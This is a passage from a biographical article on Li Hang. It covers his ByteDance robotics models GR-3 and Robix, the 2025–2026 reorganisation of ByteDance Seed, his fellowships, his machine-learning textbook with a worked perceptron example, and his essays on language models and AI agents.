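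Flow matching turns random numbers into useful ones in small steps. Suppose a recorded movement has the value 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.2. During training, the network receives a point between the two, such as 0.3, and learns to predict the difference between the end and the start, which is 1.0. When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to look up, so the network starts from a random value. It predicts the difference and adds a fifth of it to the value, then repeats this four more times. With perfect predictions, a starting value of −0.2 would pass through 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and arrive at 0.8.

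GR-3 learned from three kinds of data:

- Recordings of people steering the robot by remote control.
- Images with text from the web, which teach the first network about objects and ideas that never occur in the robot recordings.
- Recordings of human hands, made with a virtual-reality headset. People can make about 450 of these an hour, against 250 with the robot.

Models of this kind tend to ignore the instruction and infer the task from the camera images. To prevent this, the team trained GR-3 to label impossible instructions invalid, which it could do only by using the words. They sometimes replaced the original instruction with an impossible one, such as putting a knife in a basket when there was no knife on the table.

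The tests used ByteMini, a two-armed wheeled robot that the team designed, and covered three tasks: putting objects into containers, clearing a table and hanging up clothes. The team compared its model with π0, a leading model from the company Physical Intelligence, after training π0 further for each task.

For the container task, both models learned from 35,000 robot recordings of about seven seconds each, covering 101 objects. The team then tested them in four ways:

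1. With 54 familiar objects in a familiar room. The robot had six objects in front of it at a time and had to pick the right one.
2. With the same objects in four new places, including a checkout counter and a meeting room.
3. With instructions that required some thought, such as "put the animal with tentacles into the carton".
4. With 45 objects that were not in the robot recordings.

The team gave the robot separate scores for reaching for the right object and for getting it into the container, so they could tell a misunderstanding from a clumsy grip.

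GR-3 beat π0 on all three tasks. It could also adapt to a new object from ten headset recordings, which take less than a minute and a half to make. But ByteDance ran the comparison on its own robot, and for the container task, only GR-3 was trained on web images and text as well as robot recordings. Some of its lead on new objects and unusual instructions may come from that extra data. The team also trained a version of GR-3 without it, which allows a fairer comparison with π0.

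A robot also has to decide what to do next and talk to the people around it. *Robix* (2025), by H. Fang, M. Zhang, Li and six others, describes a model that plans the steps of a long task, asks when a request is unclear and changes course when somebody interrupts. A separate controller moves the arms. The team tested Robix in five real-world scenarios, with a person operating the robot in some trials and an automatic controller in others. Using a human operator let them judge the plans separately from the controller's mistakes. On 31 standard benchmarks, Robix improved on most of the skills a robot needs and kept its general abilities.

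### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead basic research in Seed. Li, who had reported to Seed's head, Zhu Wenjia, now reported to Wu, according to employees with access to the internal reporting system cited in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that several technical leaders now reported to Wu instead of Zhu. In April ByteDance merged the whole AI Lab into Seed, according to TAIBO.

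Accounts of how Li's role then changed conflict. On 16 June 2025, TAIBO cited unnamed "informed sources" as saying that Li had stepped down as head of the lab and that the internal system now listed him as "labor/consultant". AI在线's *Li Hang, head of ByteDance AI Lab, resigns* traced the claim to "self-media", the Chinese term for independent bloggers and small online accounts. On 26 June, TAIBO carried a report from AI Technology Review that Li had retired and that ByteDance had rehired him to manage the same teams. That report also gave the "labor/consultant" label and said that Kong had left in early June to start a company.

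The second version is more convincing. "Labor" is probably a translation of 劳务, the kind of service contract that Chinese companies use for people they re-hire after retirement, so the label doesn't show that Li had given up his teams. The Chinese originals of the two reports have not been found, so the exact wording can't be checked. The second version also fits Li's homepage, where he still wrote in March 2026 that he led ByteDance's teams for robotics, AI for science and responsible AI. The page was recent enough to list a journal article from 2026.

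He stopped leading the robotics team soon afterwards. In June 2026, AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture* cited a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost that the team "previously led by Li Hang" had been reporting to Zhou Chang, Seed's head of multimodal AI, for more than a month. Li had become an adviser on academic collaborations, and ByteDance was looking for someone to run its robotics technology. ByteDance Seed's *Robotics* page advertised a similar post. The LatePost report doesn't cover the science and responsible AI teams.

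Huxiu's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) reports that Zhou left in late October to start a company and that Zeng Yan (曾妍) took over the post. Zeng is probably the Y. Zeng who was first author of three of Li's papers on images and video.

Li is now Chief Scientist and Distinguished Visiting Professor at Tsinghua AIR, which describes his ByteDance posts in the past tense. AIR's staff list included him in November 2026, but no source found so far dates his appointment. His homepage did not mention AIR in March 2026, so he most likely joined between then and November. Whether he still advises ByteDance is unclear. Besides Ma, his colleagues at AIR include Hao Zhou, who used to lead the ByteDance AI Lab's teams for text generation and drug design.

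## What are his fellowships for, and what has he written for a wider public?

Li is a Fellow of IEEE, ACL and ACM, a grade the three societies reserve for members with notable achievements. All three chose him partly for his work on search.

### The three fellowships

IEEE, originally the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organisation. It made Li a Fellow in 2017 for his work at Microsoft and Huawei. The citation in its *2017 Newly Elevated Fellows* is "for contributions to machine learning for information retrieval and natural language processing". Candidates must already be Senior Members and have belonged to IEEE for at least five years. A committee from the relevant branch, in Li's case the IEEE Computer Society (2016), evaluates them, and IEEE's board appoints the Fellows. IEEE (2017) limits each year's new Fellows to 0.1%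 of its voting members, which allowed 299 that year. Tie-Yan Liu, Li's co-author on ListNet, also became a Fellow in 2017.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main international society for NLP research. To nominate a Fellow, a member must make a detailed case and find two other people to recommend the candidate, and a committee then decides. ACL chose six Fellows in 2019, including Li. It credited him with "foundational contributions in information retrieval, notably learning to rank", with strong work on deep learning and text generation for dialogue, and with "enabling the growth and commercialization of NLP in China". ACL considers service and outreach as well as research. Two of Li's teachers, Yuji Matsumoto and Jun'ichi Tsujii, had become Fellows in 2011 and 2014.

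Li is a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society that gives the Turing Award. Fellow is its highest grade of membership, and a selection committee reviews nominations made by members. Li's citation is "for contributions to machine learning for search and dialogue". He belongs to the class of 2022, because ACM described him as newly named in January 2023 and it announces each class in the following January. It did so with the 2025 Fellows, according to HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou.

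None of the three citations specifically mentions his thesis research at NEC, though IEEE's mention of natural language processing is broad enough to include it.

### Prizes and service

The China Computer Federation (CCF) gave Li the 2023 CCF-ACM Award for Artificial Intelligence for his work on information retrieval, NLP and statistical machine learning. The Chinese text of its announcement calls the award the federation's science prize for young people, probably by mistake, since Li had finished his bachelor's degree 35 years earlier.

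Tsinghua AIR says, without naming the papers, that students he advised won the best student paper awards at SIGIR 2008, the main conference on information retrieval, and at ACL's 2012 conference. The SIGIR paper was *BrowseRank*, with Yuting Liu as first author. It offered an alternative to PageRank, which relies on links that website owners can create in bulk to promote their own pages. BrowseRank instead used records of what people did in their browsers. It defined a page's importance as the share of time an average user would spend there in the long run, which depends on how often people arrive and how long they stay. If two pages get the same number of visits but people stay for 60 seconds on one and 10 on the other, the first is six times as important.

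The 2012 winner was *String Re-writing Kernel*, by Fan Bu, Li and Xiaoyan Zhu. It compares pairs of sentences by how one turns into the other. "Austen wrote Emma" becomes "Emma was written by Austen" in the same way that "Joyce wrote Ulysses" becomes "Ulysses was written by Joyce". A program that has learned from the first pair can recognise the second as a paraphrase, even though the names are all different.

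Li was programme co-chair of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, in 2010 and of SIGIR in 2017. Programme chairs organise the reviewing and decide which papers to accept. In 2022 he was president of SIGDAT, the ACL group that runs EMNLP. He has served on the editorial boards of at least eight journals. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to foresee scientific developments for diplomats, listed him as a member of its Anticipation Committee for 2025.

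### The textbook

Li's most widely read work is a textbook that, according to Tsinghua AIR, Chinese readers know as the "Blue Bible" of machine learning. It has grown with the field:

- **2012:** The first edition, *Statistical Learning Methods* (统计学习方法), covered supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the right answers attached.
- **2019:** Li's *Statistical Learning Methods (2nd edition)* added a second part on unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without given answers, for example by sorting documents into groups.
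- **2022:** Li renamed the book *Machine Learning Methods* (机器学习方法) and added deep learning.
- **2025:** The second edition under the new title came out.

Lu Lin and Huanqiang Zeng translated Li's *Machine Learning Methods* into English, and Springer released the hardback in December 2023 with 2024 as its official year. Its 532 pages cover supervised and unsupervised learning, roughly the same material as the 2019 Chinese book. A newer English edition also explains transformers and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that companies have used to train chatbots.

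Most chapters explain a single method. Li breaks each method down into a model, a strategy and an algorithm. The model is the set of candidate functions, the strategy is the standard for judging them, and the algorithm is the procedure for finding a good one. He derives the mathematics in full and works through small examples. Readers need some calculus, linear algebra and probability.

The perceptron, one of the simplest methods in the book, shows how the three parts fit together. Suppose a program has to recognise spam by counting links and exclamation marks (the example is invented). The model is a weighted sum:

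$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{links} + w_2 \times \text{exclamation marks} + b$$

A positive score means spam, and a negative one means ordinary mail. The strategy is to make the misclassified emails lie as close as possible, in total, to the line between the two groups, until none are left on the wrong side. The algorithm starts with every number at zero and goes through the emails. When it gets a spam email wrong, it adds that email's counts to the weights and 1 to $b$. When it gets an ordinary email wrong, it subtracts them. A score of zero counts as wrong. With one email of each kind, this takes three corrections:

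| Email the program gets wrong | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ | New $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, with 2 links and 2 exclamation marks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary, with no links and 1 exclamation mark | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The ordinary email again | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The spam email now scores 3 and the ordinary one −1, so the program stops. It has learned to classify emails by their links and ignore exclamation marks. Li proves in the book that if a straight line can separate the two groups, the perceptron always finds one after a finite number of corrections.

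By April 2019 the publisher had printed 152,000 copies. Tsinghua AIR now reports sales of over 360,000, apparently for all versions together, so more than half of those sales must have come after the second edition appeared, when deep learning had displaced many of the methods in the original book.

### Language models and the brain

Li's best-known essay is *Language Models: Past, Present, and Future*, which he wrote in 2021 for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It came out in July 2022, although his homepage gives the year as 2023. The essay gives readers outside the field an overview of language models and explains intuitively what they do and where they fall short.

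The basic idea is more than a century old. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He found that a vowel came next about 66% of the time after a consonant, but only 13% of the time after another vowel. One letter therefore helps to predict the next. A modern language model does the same with words or pieces of words, and it takes all the earlier ones into account:

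$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

In the essay, Li argued that these models should process language more as humans do. He explained in his interview with ACM that he mainly wanted to borrow from the brain at the level of what it computes, the first of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying a computing system. The other two are the procedure the system uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Li's proposal therefore doesn't require artificial neurons to resemble real ones.

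Li suggested that models should learn from images as well as text, because people understand language with the help of sight and other senses. He also proposed a new kind of transformer with two modules named after regions of the brain. The "Wernicke" module would decide what to say, and the "Broca" module how to say it. Li expected this to give people more control over what a model writes.

He also expected it to save data and computing power, because a model could learn sentence patterns and vocabulary separately. In a language with 100 sentence patterns and 1,000 verbs that fit all of them, a learner would need 100,000 examples to cover every combination, but might need only 1,100 to learn the patterns and verbs separately. The real saving would be much smaller, because ordinary transformers already generalise to unseen combinations.

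The biology behind the second suggestion is also weaker than Li made it sound. He assigned grammar to Broca's area and vocabulary to Wernicke's. Many neuroscientists now consider this too simple, because brain scans show both regions responding to grammar and to word meaning. The evidence is better for a division between the brain's language system and the systems it uses for reasoning and knowledge of the world. Li's design could still work as engineering even if the brain works differently, but the argument for trying it is weaker.

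Li kept returning to the difference between grammar and vocabulary. In 2025 he wrote a paper with S. Zhang and Y. Lin on "function tokens", mostly punctuation marks and small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They proposed that a model retrieves much of its knowledge when it processes these tokens, and that it acquires much of that knowledge by learning to predict what follows them. This time Li looked for the distinction inside ordinary transformers instead of designing a new one around it.

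### How his forecasts have held up

In the 2023 interview, Li correctly predicted more progress soon on models that combine language with images. ByteDance Seed presents its Seed2.0 model as a major upgrade in understanding images and other material besides text, and Li's robot model GR-3 builds on a model that combines language with images. The forecast was fairly safe, because he had been working on such models and, as he noted, they had advanced significantly in the previous two years.

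The two-module transformer has not caught on. None of the leading models of 2026 is known to have separate parts for meaning and grammar, and developers have found other ways to control what models write, chiefly further training on human feedback. Li had called the idea very challenging but worth exploring.

ACM also asked him which longstanding problem in machine learning would see progress soon. He declined to predict but listed some hopes. He wanted a mathematical theory that would explain precisely how deep learning works and guide its development. He also wanted systems that were easier to explain, more reliable and fairer in their decisions, qualities that became more important as companies put the systems to use. The "Trustworthy LLMs" survey, which he co-wrote later that year, took up several of these concerns.

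He called ChatGPT a big success that demonstrated the potential of language models, and said in the same answer that their limitations were evident. He did not mention the risk of losing control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. These remarks don't show how soon he thinks AGI might arrive or how dangerous he thinks it would be.

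### A common design for agents

Li's most recent essay is about agents, which he had also worked on at ByteDance. In *General Framework of AI Agents*, Li (2026) argued that software agents and robots had become similar enough for a single design to describe both. The design has six parts: a multimodal language model, tools, a memory, an encoder, a decoder for text and other media, and a decoder for actions.

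Suppose somebody asks a household robot to bring their usual mug. The encoder turns the camera images and the spoken request into a form the language model can use. The model looks up in memory which mug the person means and plans the task. It might use a tool, such as a map of the house, to find the kitchen. The action decoder then turns each step of the plan into movements, and the other decoder produces a spoken reply. A software agent works similarly, but it clicks and types instead of moving arms.

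Li again compared the design with how the brain processes information. The specialised parts now surround a single language model, whereas in 2022 he had wanted to divide the model itself. The newer design is closer to how companies build agents.

He reported that the leading agents so far, including several from ByteDance Seed, all fit the framework. This is weak support, because the framework is broad enough to fit almost any agent built around a language model. His more specific claim is that developers build agents through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. That claim is harder to apply to all robots. GR-3, for example, learned its movements by imitating recordings.
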